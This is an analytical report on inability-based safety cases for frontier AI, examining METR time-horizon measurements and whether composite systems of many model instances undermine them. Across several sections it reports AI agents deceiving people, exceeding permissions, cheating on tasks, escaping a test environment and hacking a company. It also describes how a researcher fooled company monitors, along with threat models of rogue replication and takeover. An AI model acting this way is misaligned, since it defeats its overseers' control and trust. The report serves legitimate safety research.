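# Arguing that an AI system is safe because no single model can sustain long tasks

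## Safety cases, inability arguments and time horizons

Developers of advanced AI systems must decide whether a new system is safe enough to release, and increasingly they must explain that decision to outsiders. They might argue that the system is too weak to do serious harm. In the version this report examines, the model can finish jobs that take a skilled person an hour or two, say, but not jobs that take weeks, and the feared harm needs weeks of work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reasoned along these lines in its 2025 assessments of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The composition objection is that many short runs, joined by software or by people, may achieve what no single run can. Both sides take their terms from safety engineering and AI measurement.

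### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a document in which a developer argues step by step, citing evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had traditionally shown safety by following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following rules made developers examine their systems thoroughly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the practice could extend to the most capable AI systems.

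Buhl and colleagues give a safety case four parts. The objective is the standard that the system has to meet, the argument is the set of claims meant to show that it does, the evidence supports those claims, and the scope states the conditions under which the case holds. In their sketch for a model of the time, the objective is a yearly chance below one in ten million that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The scope covers a model that anyone with a free online account can use. It allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act), and for some further training. The developer has to prepare a new case if changes go beyond those allowances. The system is presumed unsafe, and the developer has to persuade readers otherwise. Buhl and colleagues intend the sketch only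 as an illustration. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a layout known as claims-arguments-evidence. It begins with a broad claim that nobody could test directly, such as that the system gives no real help to cyberattackers, and works down to claims that a test can settle. Most of the steps are of two types. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. For example, the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk if it poses none through each known route of attack, provided the list of routes is complete. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. For example, the system is poor at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can exploit) if it fails a set of vulnerability-finding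 tests, provided the tests resemble the real work. Each of these conditions appears in the diagram as a side-claim and needs its own support. The evidence is at the bottom, in this case a test result in which the system scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice.

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might fail despite its evidence. In the vulnerability example, one defeater would be that the testers gave the system poorer tools than a real attacker would. Goemans and colleagues want developers to include defeaters in the safety case. They also state the top-level objective in words, because they think nobody can yet link test scores to a probability like one in ten million without implying more rigour than exists.

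### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument holds that the system could not cause the harm even without safeguards (the robber is an infant). A control argument holds that the system could not cause the harm given the restrictions and monitoring around it (the robber is in jail). A trustworthiness argument holds that the system could cause the harm but will reliably behave well (the robber does not steal). A deference argument relies on the word of AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts (the head of the security firm says the diamond is secure).

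Inability was the default safety argument for the models of 2024. Goemans and colleagues called it the simplest and best understood of the arguments, and said developers already relied on it, openly or tacitly. The tests it requires already existed in some form, and Clymer and colleagues thought the systems of early 2024 were "utterly incapable" of causing catastrophic outcomes in any plausible setting. A control argument, by contrast, requires secure model weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) and safeguards that work even when a system tries to get round them. Clymer and colleagues thought trustworthiness arguments for advanced systems would probably require fundamental research first. A developer making an inability argument also doesn't have to claim anything about what the system is trying to do.

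Clymer and colleagues did not expect inability arguments to work indefinitely. They rated them strong on practicality and on the confidence they can give, but weak on scalability, since a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. Even while the argument holds, a developer should show a margin of safety, meaning that the system falls far short of the dangerous capability. The margin is needed because testers are unlikely to find the best scaffold for a given task, and scaffolding keeps improving after release. It is easiest to show for a capability that comes in degrees, such as the length of task a system can complete.

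### How METR computes a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure in its current form.

The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips.

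METR measured the length of a task by how long people take to complete it. For the longer tasks, it timed professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, who generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents. It took the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. For 21 tasks, it had to estimate the time instead. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and METR scored every attempt as a success or a failure.

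The last step is to fit a curve. If a task takes a human time t, and the agent has horizon h, the assumed chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The researchers choose h and β for each agent to match its record of successes and failures. When t equals h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

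Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those figures imply a β of roughly 1, so the success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. The agent would still have about a one-in-five chance of completing a four-hour task and a one-in-nine chance of completing an eight-hour task. Success on a task several times longer than the 50% horizon is therefore unlikely but possible, and a developer who needs the agent to be unable to cause the harm has to look well beyond the 50% point.

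Repeated attempts at the same task often have the same result, though, so they can't all be treated as independent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's regularly updated web page, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third. The outcome varied from run to run only on the remaining third, where trying again would have helped.

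### What the number means

An AI system's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, expressed as the time a human expert would need for them. Thomas Kwa, in a note on the measure's limitations from METR (2026), describes it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Many readers wrongly take a two-hour horizon to mean that the system can work alone for two hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and an agent could run for a week and still have a one-hour horizon.

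METR measures serial work and deliberately leaves out work that splits easily. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts.

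The human in the comparison is also a newcomer. Kwa and colleagues gave some problems from METR's own code to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained that code. By that ratio, an hour on METR's scale could equal about three to twelve minutes of a maintainer's time. An estimate that a harm would take "a month of expert work" therefore needs to specify whether the expert is a newcomer or already knows the system.

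The result is not very precise, especially for the strongest models. In January, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measure, which expanded the set to 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. Only five of those 31 had measured human times; the rest had estimates. In a March analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that the selection of tasks alone often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in both directions.

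The same analysis showed that a model's estimated 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. The author took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and changed all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. The estimate fell to 9 hours because the best-fitting curve was steeper without those failures, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled. A safety case that quotes only the 50% horizon therefore relies on a figure that can change by a quarter even when performance on long tasks stays the same.

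High reliability is harder still to measure. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, more than the whole set contains. METR's latest revision, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still scores difficulty by human completion time and adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

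### Models, instances, agents and composite systems

A safety case has to distinguish between models, instances, agents and composite systems, which people often conflate when they use the convenient shorthand that a model has a time horizon. Suppose someone wants to search a large web-server program for security flaws. The model is the trained network, which does nothing until somebody runs it. An instance is one running copy of that model, with its own context and its own task, such as reading a single source file. An agent is an instance with a scaffold that lets it run commands, keep notes and carry on until it has an answer. A composite system is several instances, models, tools or people working together on one outcome, such as thirty agents that each search a different part of the program, a script that discards duplicate findings, and a security researcher who decides which leads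 deserve more work.

METR's time-horizon figure describes an agent, which is a model combined with a scaffold. Its evaluators choose the scaffold after trials on a small separate set of tasks, then run the agent on the full set. The choice of scaffold can affect the result. While preparing version 1.1, METR ran five models on the same tasks with its old and new testing software. With the new software, the estimated horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 for OpenAI's o3 and rose from 122 minutes to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those shifts are well within the error bars, but o3 and the older GPT-4o scored significantly better with the old software, which METR took as reasonable evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and the prompts.

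Clymer and colleagues call everything a developer deploys a "macrosystem", made up of AI models, other software and humans. Their example is OpenAI's millions of GPT-4 instances together with the contractors who review flagged outputs. In their procedure, the developer breaks the macrosystem into smaller subsystems and asks whether any of them could cause the harm alone, then separately asks whether they could cause it by interacting. A time horizon for one agent bears on the first question, but the second needs its own evidence.

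### The harms in question

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by what route, and which capabilities they need to do it. Three threat models recur in arguments based on time horizons.

In automated AI research, AI systems do so much of the work of building their successors that progress moves faster than humans can oversee it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI speeding up the development of future AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far this process had gone at Anthropic.

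In rogue replication, an AI system escapes its developer's control, runs copies of itself elsewhere, and acquires and holds the money and computing power it needs to keep operating. Clymer and colleagues describe a version in which the copies survive online at a profit until they have built up substantial funds.

In misuse, a person with harmful aims uses an AI system to do what they otherwise couldn't, such as making a biological weapon. Goemans and colleagues specify each misuse case by its actor, route and target. In one example, AI help lets a technical non-expert find flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.

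In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview with one of the researchers behind the measure, Rein explains that METR chose its tasks partly because the threat models that most concern it depend on skill in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. These are also fields in which a program can check the answers. A time horizon measured on software tasks may be a poor guide to a harm whose hard steps require other skills. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

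## The argument from a short time horizon

An inability argument based on task length, as reconstructed here, has three premises. METR and the developers discussed below rely on versions of the first two, but none of them sets out all three.

1. The harm requires a task at least as long as some threshold, measured in the working time of a human expert.
2. The model's time horizon is well below that threshold.
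3. No composite system built from the model has a much longer time horizon than the one measured for the model.

If all three premises hold, the model is very unlikely to cause the harm, either alone or as part of a larger system. The third, the bridging premise, connects the agent that evaluators tested with everything people might build from the same model.

The conclusion doesn't follow without it. Suppose a harm takes 40 hours of expert work and a model has a two-hour horizon, so the first two premises are true. Suppose also that someone writes a script that hands pieces of the job to many instances of the model and has other instances check the results. If this setup has an even chance of finishing the job, the harm is within reach, although the model's own horizon is still two hours. The first two premises support only the narrower conclusion that a single run of the tested agent is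 unlikely to cause the harm.

The smaller the margin, the more the bridging premise has to rule out. In this example, the argument holds as long as composite systems multiply the model's horizon by less than 20. If the next model has a ten-hour horizon, the multiplier must be less than four. The real limits are lower, because no developer could accept anything close to an even chance of catastrophe. Progress in single models can therefore make the argument fail even if nobody learns anything new about composite systems.

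A developer cannot avoid the bridging premise by defining length differently in the first premise. METR's scale counts only serial work, so a harm that splits into a thousand independent one-hour jobs counts as one hour, and the first premise is false. If the developer counts total labour instead, the first premise is true, but the third is in doubt because a thousand instances could share the work. Under either definition, the developer has to show how far the harmful work can be divided, and a time horizon measured on one agent provides no evidence about that.

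### METR's assessments of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

The clearest real case is METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. That assessment built on METR's assessment of GPT-5 in August, which OpenAI summarised in the GPT-5 system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests). GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to be capable of rogue replication, or to sabotage AI development or strategically mislead researchers about its abilities. METR thought this would probably still hold after one more improvement as large as the step from o3 to GPT-5. It wanted that margin because a model can cause these harms inside the company before release. By the time METR got access to GPT-5, the best time to take precautions against them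 had already passed.

In November, METR assessed what OpenAI's models might be able to do over the following six months. It treated automated AI research and rogue replication as the two main precursors of an AI takeover, and thought takeover risk was probably low as long as AI systems lacked the capabilities for both. METR checked whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fitted the historical trend, extended the trend forward, and compared the result with what each precursor would require.

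GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 30 minutes, compared with 26 minutes for GPT-5. METR allowed the model 32 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt, the largest budget METR had ever used. The model gained little from tokens beyond the first five million, so a longer run by the same agent would probably not have changed the result much.

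METR also checked whether its scoring had made the model look weaker than it was. It had marked 14 runs as failures because the model cheated, and counting those as successes raised the horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks instead raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Both changes together gave 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper confidence limit of 17.4 hours, which METR still considered far from concerning. The model also failed all five attempts at a stargazing planner and all five at a text-based adventure game, projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours.

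METR made the projection by resampling its data many times. Each sample gave an estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon and an estimate of how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown. METR assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier, which brings all later progress forward. It took the 97.5th percentile of the results as an upper bound, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most ways of doing the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and adopted 20 hours as a conservative ceiling. The projection assumed no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power.

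### Why METR judged a 20-hour horizon to be low risk

METR didn't put a number on the threshold. It judged that 20 hours was still below it, and gave several reasons.

An agent with a horizon under 20 hours would fail more than half the time at tasks that take an expert longer than that, such as setting up a language-model service that keeps working when hardware breaks. Its 80% horizon would probably be about a quarter as long, so it would fail more than one time in five on day-long tasks, such as building an expert player for a new board game. METR had also found that agents do worse in messy real settings than on its tests. Agents that could solve many hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when asked to stock a vending machine or organise a simple party.

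For automated AI research, METR added that the time people spend checking AI's work limits the speedup. If a person still has to spend a fraction r of the original working time on a job, AI can't speed the job up by more than a factor of 1/r. METR thought that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write it, at least in some areas. A tenfold acceleration would therefore require close to full automation with minimal oversight, and METR expected agents to be too unreliable for that. It also cited its own uplift study, which compared what people achieve with and without AI. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

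An agent attempting rogue replication would face opponents, such as police and fraud-prevention teams trying to detect it. METR thought that holding out against them would require much more complex and reliable operations than on-trend agents could manage.

The first premise depends on these expert judgements about what the harms require. METR had no measurement of how long the tasks involved in either harm take. Because it didn't say how far above 20 hours the threshold lies, readers can't work out how much a composite system could add before the conclusion failed. If the threshold were just above 20 hours, a composite system would need about 7.4 times the measured horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to reach it, but only about 1.5 times the horizon that METR projected for April 2026.

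### Where the bridging premise entered

METR tried two other scaffolds to see whether they would improve the result. One was Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents. The other was a simple scaffold with "autocompaction", which condenses the agent's earlier work when its context fills up so that it can continue. Both seemed to do worse than METR's standard scaffold, and with Codex the estimated horizon was under an hour. The comparison was rough because METR couldn't run them on exactly the same tasks. METR also suspected that Codex suits different workflows, and it had spent much less time refining the autocompaction scaffold. It thought a better scaffold might exist but was unlikely to change the conclusions.

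Each of these scaffolds runs one agent. METR's report does not describe any test in which several instances worked together or a person directed the model. METR calculated a horizon for a hypothetical agent that matched the best-performing agent on each task, but only to find out how long a horizon its task set could measure.

For what it couldn't test, METR relied on statements from OpenAI, which it summarised in a table:

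| What METR assumed | What OpenAI stated |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to make the results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not much better than earlier ones at underperforming on purpose or tampering with tests | The measured capabilities fitted the growth in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
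| METR's results agreed with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted the core results, and had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and kept some human oversight of security-critical functions |
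| The assumptions behind the 20-hour ceiling were reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them |

Of everything in the assessment, the third row comes closest to supporting the bridging premise. An internal tool that coordinates many instances would presumably count as a tool that improves performance, so OpenAI's statement covers some composite systems. But it covers only those that OpenAI knew about, and METR didn't verify any of the statements. The wording had also changed since August, when OpenAI stated that no known techniques or tools would drastically improve GPT-5's performance. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it stated that it had shared any that did, which leaves open whether some exist. Both versions are summaries, so the change may mean little.

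METR also had some indirect evidence from earlier agents, including GPT-5, which people were already using in ways no evaluator controlled. If simple combinations of those agents had been far more capable than single ones, that would probably have started to show in their real-world impact. Instead, METR had seen agents generally achieve less in practice than their test scores suggested. This evidence reasonably supports the bridging premise for models that people have used for some time, but it is weaker for a new model and weaker still for models six months away.

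### What METR did not claim

METR is an outside evaluator, and it did not present its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a safety case. It did not state or defend the bridging premise. It left out misuse, chemical and biological weapons, persuasion, and the model's alignment (whether it would try to cause harm). When METR assessed GPT-5, it considered whether the AI might sabotage the developer's work, but this time it set most of that question aside because a convincing answer might require working much more closely with the company. It also warned that AI systems might contribute to a takeover without passing through either precursor, and that it could not rule out a break in the trend.

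METR also did not present the assessment as formal oversight. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR said this review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information.

The three-premise argument is also simpler than METR's reasoning, which drew on other benchmarks, samples of the model's written reasoning and evaluators' impressions of the model. Most of that evidence concerned whether the measured horizon was accurate, so it strengthened the second premise but not the third.

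### OpenAI's use of the argument

The clearest example of a developer making this argument is OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026). Under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links a model's capabilities to required safeguards, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model with that skill might copy itself out of the company or sabotage research during internal use. OpenAI argued that such a model would also need "long-range autonomy" to succeed, and that there was no evidence yet that GPT-5.3-Codex had it. OpenAI therefore concluded that the framework did not require its safeguards against misaligned behaviour in internal use.

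This argument uses looser versions of the first two premises. OpenAI named a capability that the harm requires but set no threshold for it. It acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. When nobody has a good test for a capability, a lack of evidence for it is a weak reason to believe it is absent. OpenAI also didn't discuss whether many instances working inside the company could together achieve what one could not.

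Other results in the same document are mixed. The security company Irregular found that the model solved none of its challenges in planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations, which supports OpenAI's claim. But OpenAI thought the model's steady progress through simulated network attacks suggested improved long-horizon autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed that the model was still finding new results after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of analysis.

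Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, gave GPT-5.3-Codex tasks such as planting a hidden flaw in another model. The model's average best-of-ten score was 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on inability. The tasks were short, the setting was simple, and the instructions explicitly told the model to commit sabotage, so the scores don't show that it could run a long campaign undetected. But it was good at the kind of short steps that a composite system would join together.

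Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI raised a problem similar to the composition objection, but only for its misuse safeguards, not for its claim about long-range autonomy. Among the remaining risks of misuse, it listed "mosaic decomposition", in which an attacker splits a complex campaign into small requests that each look low-risk. It called this risk under-studied.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this law by releasing the model without the required safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. A spokesperson said the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that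 OpenAI couldn't prove the capability was absent, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Critics also rejected OpenAI's explanation that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

OpenAI used the argument again in April for GPT-5.5. It reported in the system card that it had found no evidence of the long-range autonomy needed to escape or to sabotage research. This time it cited both TerminalBench and the experience of staff, who had seen limits in how well the model stayed coherent and kept to a goal. Staff experience is better evidence on composite systems than a benchmark score, because staff can combine instances and steer them as they like, but OpenAI gave no details of how they had worked. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The UK AI Security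 Institute, which ran the test, estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours, but the network had no active defences.

Task length also matters in OpenAI's argument that its models can't yet do the work of a mid-career research engineer. One of its tests contains 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, and the best of the three models compared in the GPT-5.5 card scored 5.8%. In another test, models debug failed research experiments, and GPT-5.5 was less reliable on bugs that had taken researchers longer to fix. OpenAI scored the 20 problems on a single attempt each, so the result doesn't show what a group of instances could do by proposing and testing many explanations.

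In biology, OpenAI did test something closer to a composite system. GPT-5 was near the High threshold, so OpenAI also ran its biology tests on a version that uses parallel computation to answer, because this can raise scores. OpenAI warned in the GPT-5 card that all its evaluations give a lower bound on capability, since longer runs, "novel interactions" or different scaffolding could bring out more. That warning is hard to reconcile with assuming the bridging premise without support.

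In July 2026, critics returned to the February claim after OpenAI disclosed that two later models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. Nolan wrote in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) that the models had reportedly operated on their own for days. The incident means that OpenAI could rely on a lack of long-range autonomy for only a few months, though it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was not involved.

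### Google's arguments from other missing capabilities

Google has made inability arguments that don't depend on task length. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) considers how a model might sabotage code, research or decisions. Drawing on a 2025 paper by Phuong and colleagues, the report argues that to cause severe harm in these ways, a model would need basic situational awareness (knowing what it is and where it is running) and stealth at the level of the best humans. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of 11 situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. Google described this research as nascent and set no explicit risk acceptance criteria for the tests.

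Combining instances may be less of a problem for a safety argument based on poor stealth than for one based on short time horizons. Several instances can split a long task, but they also create more activity for monitors to notice, so a group of models that each hide badly could be easier to catch than one.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) deems the risk from any model acceptable if the model reaches none of the framework's capability levels, because it should then lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. To account for composite systems, Google tries to test the model with suitable scaffolding, computing power and other aids, so that the evaluations also cover "systems that will likely be produced with the model". This is a commitment to gather evidence for the bridging premise, and its value depends on which systems Google builds and tests.

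For automated AI research, Google also accepts evidence of how much AI has sped up its own work, because it thinks other groups are unlikely to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does. This evidence covers composite systems without anyone having to list them, since Google's researchers have a strong incentive to combine models, tools and people however works best. The same reasoning would not apply to misuse, because Google acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than its evaluators do.

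### METR's move to company-wide assessments

METR announced in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) that it would assess the risk from each company as a whole instead of concentrating on one model at a time. It also noted that most of its original time-horizon tasks took people eight hours or less and that leading models could already complete many of them.

The first result was METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. From the start, METR studied a system of agents rather than a single agent. It assessed the possibility of a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

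According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report March - June 2026* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR based these conclusions on three kinds of evidence.

METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. The agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which one took egregious action to gain long-term power. To test monitoring, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting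 as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. A model that has to reason in writing can't keep such notes private, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

By this account, a developer could no longer rely on models having a short time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check. Models still could not conceal and defend a rogue deployment, but METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

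METR still assessed single models. In its June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said that catastrophic loss of control from current models is limited more by their capability than by their alignment. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It could not base this conclusion on a time horizon, because its estimates differed more than twentyfold depending on how it counted the model's cheating, so it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

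METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* now proposes that METR investigate three questions about a company as a whole: whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment, whether the developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI automation is accelerating the growth of capabilities inside the company. The third would involve measuring the output of the whole composite system, including the people in it.

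## How far below the threshold current models are

The second premise, that the model's time horizon is well below the threshold, looked sound in November 2025, when METR measured a horizon of under three hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, against a ceiling of 20 hours. A year later, the strongest models have passed 20 hours on tasks that a program can check. Their horizons in everyday research work are much shorter, so a developer who still wants to rely on the premise has to explain which measurement the argument should use.

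### The update of November 2026

METR found in its update of 20 November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal reported this in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), relaying an account in The Information. The length of task that leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures fit METR's earlier measurements. In January, METR put the horizon of GPT-5, a model from August 2025, at 3 hours 34 minutes. Growing from that to about 40 hours takes three and a half doublings, or just over a year at 3.6 months each.

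A 40-hour horizon is twice METR's 20-hour ceiling. METR never said that longer horizons were dangerous, so passing the ceiling doesn't show that an agent could cause the harm. But nobody could repeat the 2025 assessment today with the same numbers, because it relied on agents failing more than half the time at tasks longer than 20 hours. By METR's formula, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete a 20-hour task about two times in three, if its success rate falls as gradually with task length as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did.

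METR's projection also added six months of growth and a 60-day allowance for unreleased models. At the current pace, six months of growth would raise 40 hours to about 127, and the extra 60 days would raise it to about 185, more than a working month. Those are central estimates, and an upper bound like METR's would be higher. A developer reusing the argument would therefore have to defend a threshold of several hundred hours, and METR's reasons for accepting 20 hours don't justify one that high.

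### How the 2025 projection turned out

In November 2025, METR put an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes on the time horizon of OpenAI's models in April 2026. The models it measured over the winter stayed below that. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, from December, had a horizon of about six hours, half that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On 20 March, Opus 4.6 still had the longest horizon METR had measured, at 11 hours 59 minutes, so GPT-5.3-Codex must also have been below the bound.

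The check is incomplete because METR's projection covered OpenAI's most capable models, including any unreleased ones. In May, METR still listed no time horizon for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had described in an April system card.

METR had also changed its tasks, making the projection on its original set and measuring the later models on the expanded set from January. That switch alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. The same increases would move the projected bound to between about 15 and 21 hours. A different choice of tasks could thus have raised the bound to METR's ceiling without any change in the models. The switch also shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

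### Why the measurement fails near the top of the scale

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, evaluators need tasks it usually completes and tasks it usually fails. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, which left few failures to show where its success rate drops. METR's 95% confidence interval for the model ran from about 5 hours to 66. METR noted in March that none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours, so the upper half of that range is longer than any task the model had attempted.

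METR calculates these intervals by resampling its results many times, first by family of similar tasks, then by task, then by attempt, and refitting the curve each time. Some samples contain few of the long tasks that the model failed, so the fitted curve stays above one half until tasks are dozens of hours long. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the first estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14 and a half hours to something like 8 or 20. Whether the model reached the level that METR had used as its ceiling could therefore have depended on one task.

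An inability argument needs an upper bound, because its conclusion is that the model can't do something. The point estimate is only the best guess, and the true horizon may well be longer. These are METR's figures for three models:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Upper end compared with 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 0.4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 0.6 times |
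| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 5 h to 66 h | 3.3 times |

The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate a correction in March, when METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. All three point estimates are under 20 hours. For GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the whole interval is also under 20 hours, which statistically supports the premise that their horizons were below that level. For Opus 4.6, the data were compatible with a horizon more than three times that level, so a developer could have truthfully reported a 12-hour horizon without statistical support for the claim that the real one was below 20 hours.

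In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, to its page. The same day, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. After that, no result from those tasks could still show that a leading model was under 20 hours.

### Errors that the interval leaves out

METR's intervals account for variation in the choice of tasks and the outcomes of attempts, but not for uncertainty in the human times, which is considerable. In its March analysis, METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Most of the longest tasks had only estimates. Because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, METR suspects that many of its longest tasks are shorter than labeled.

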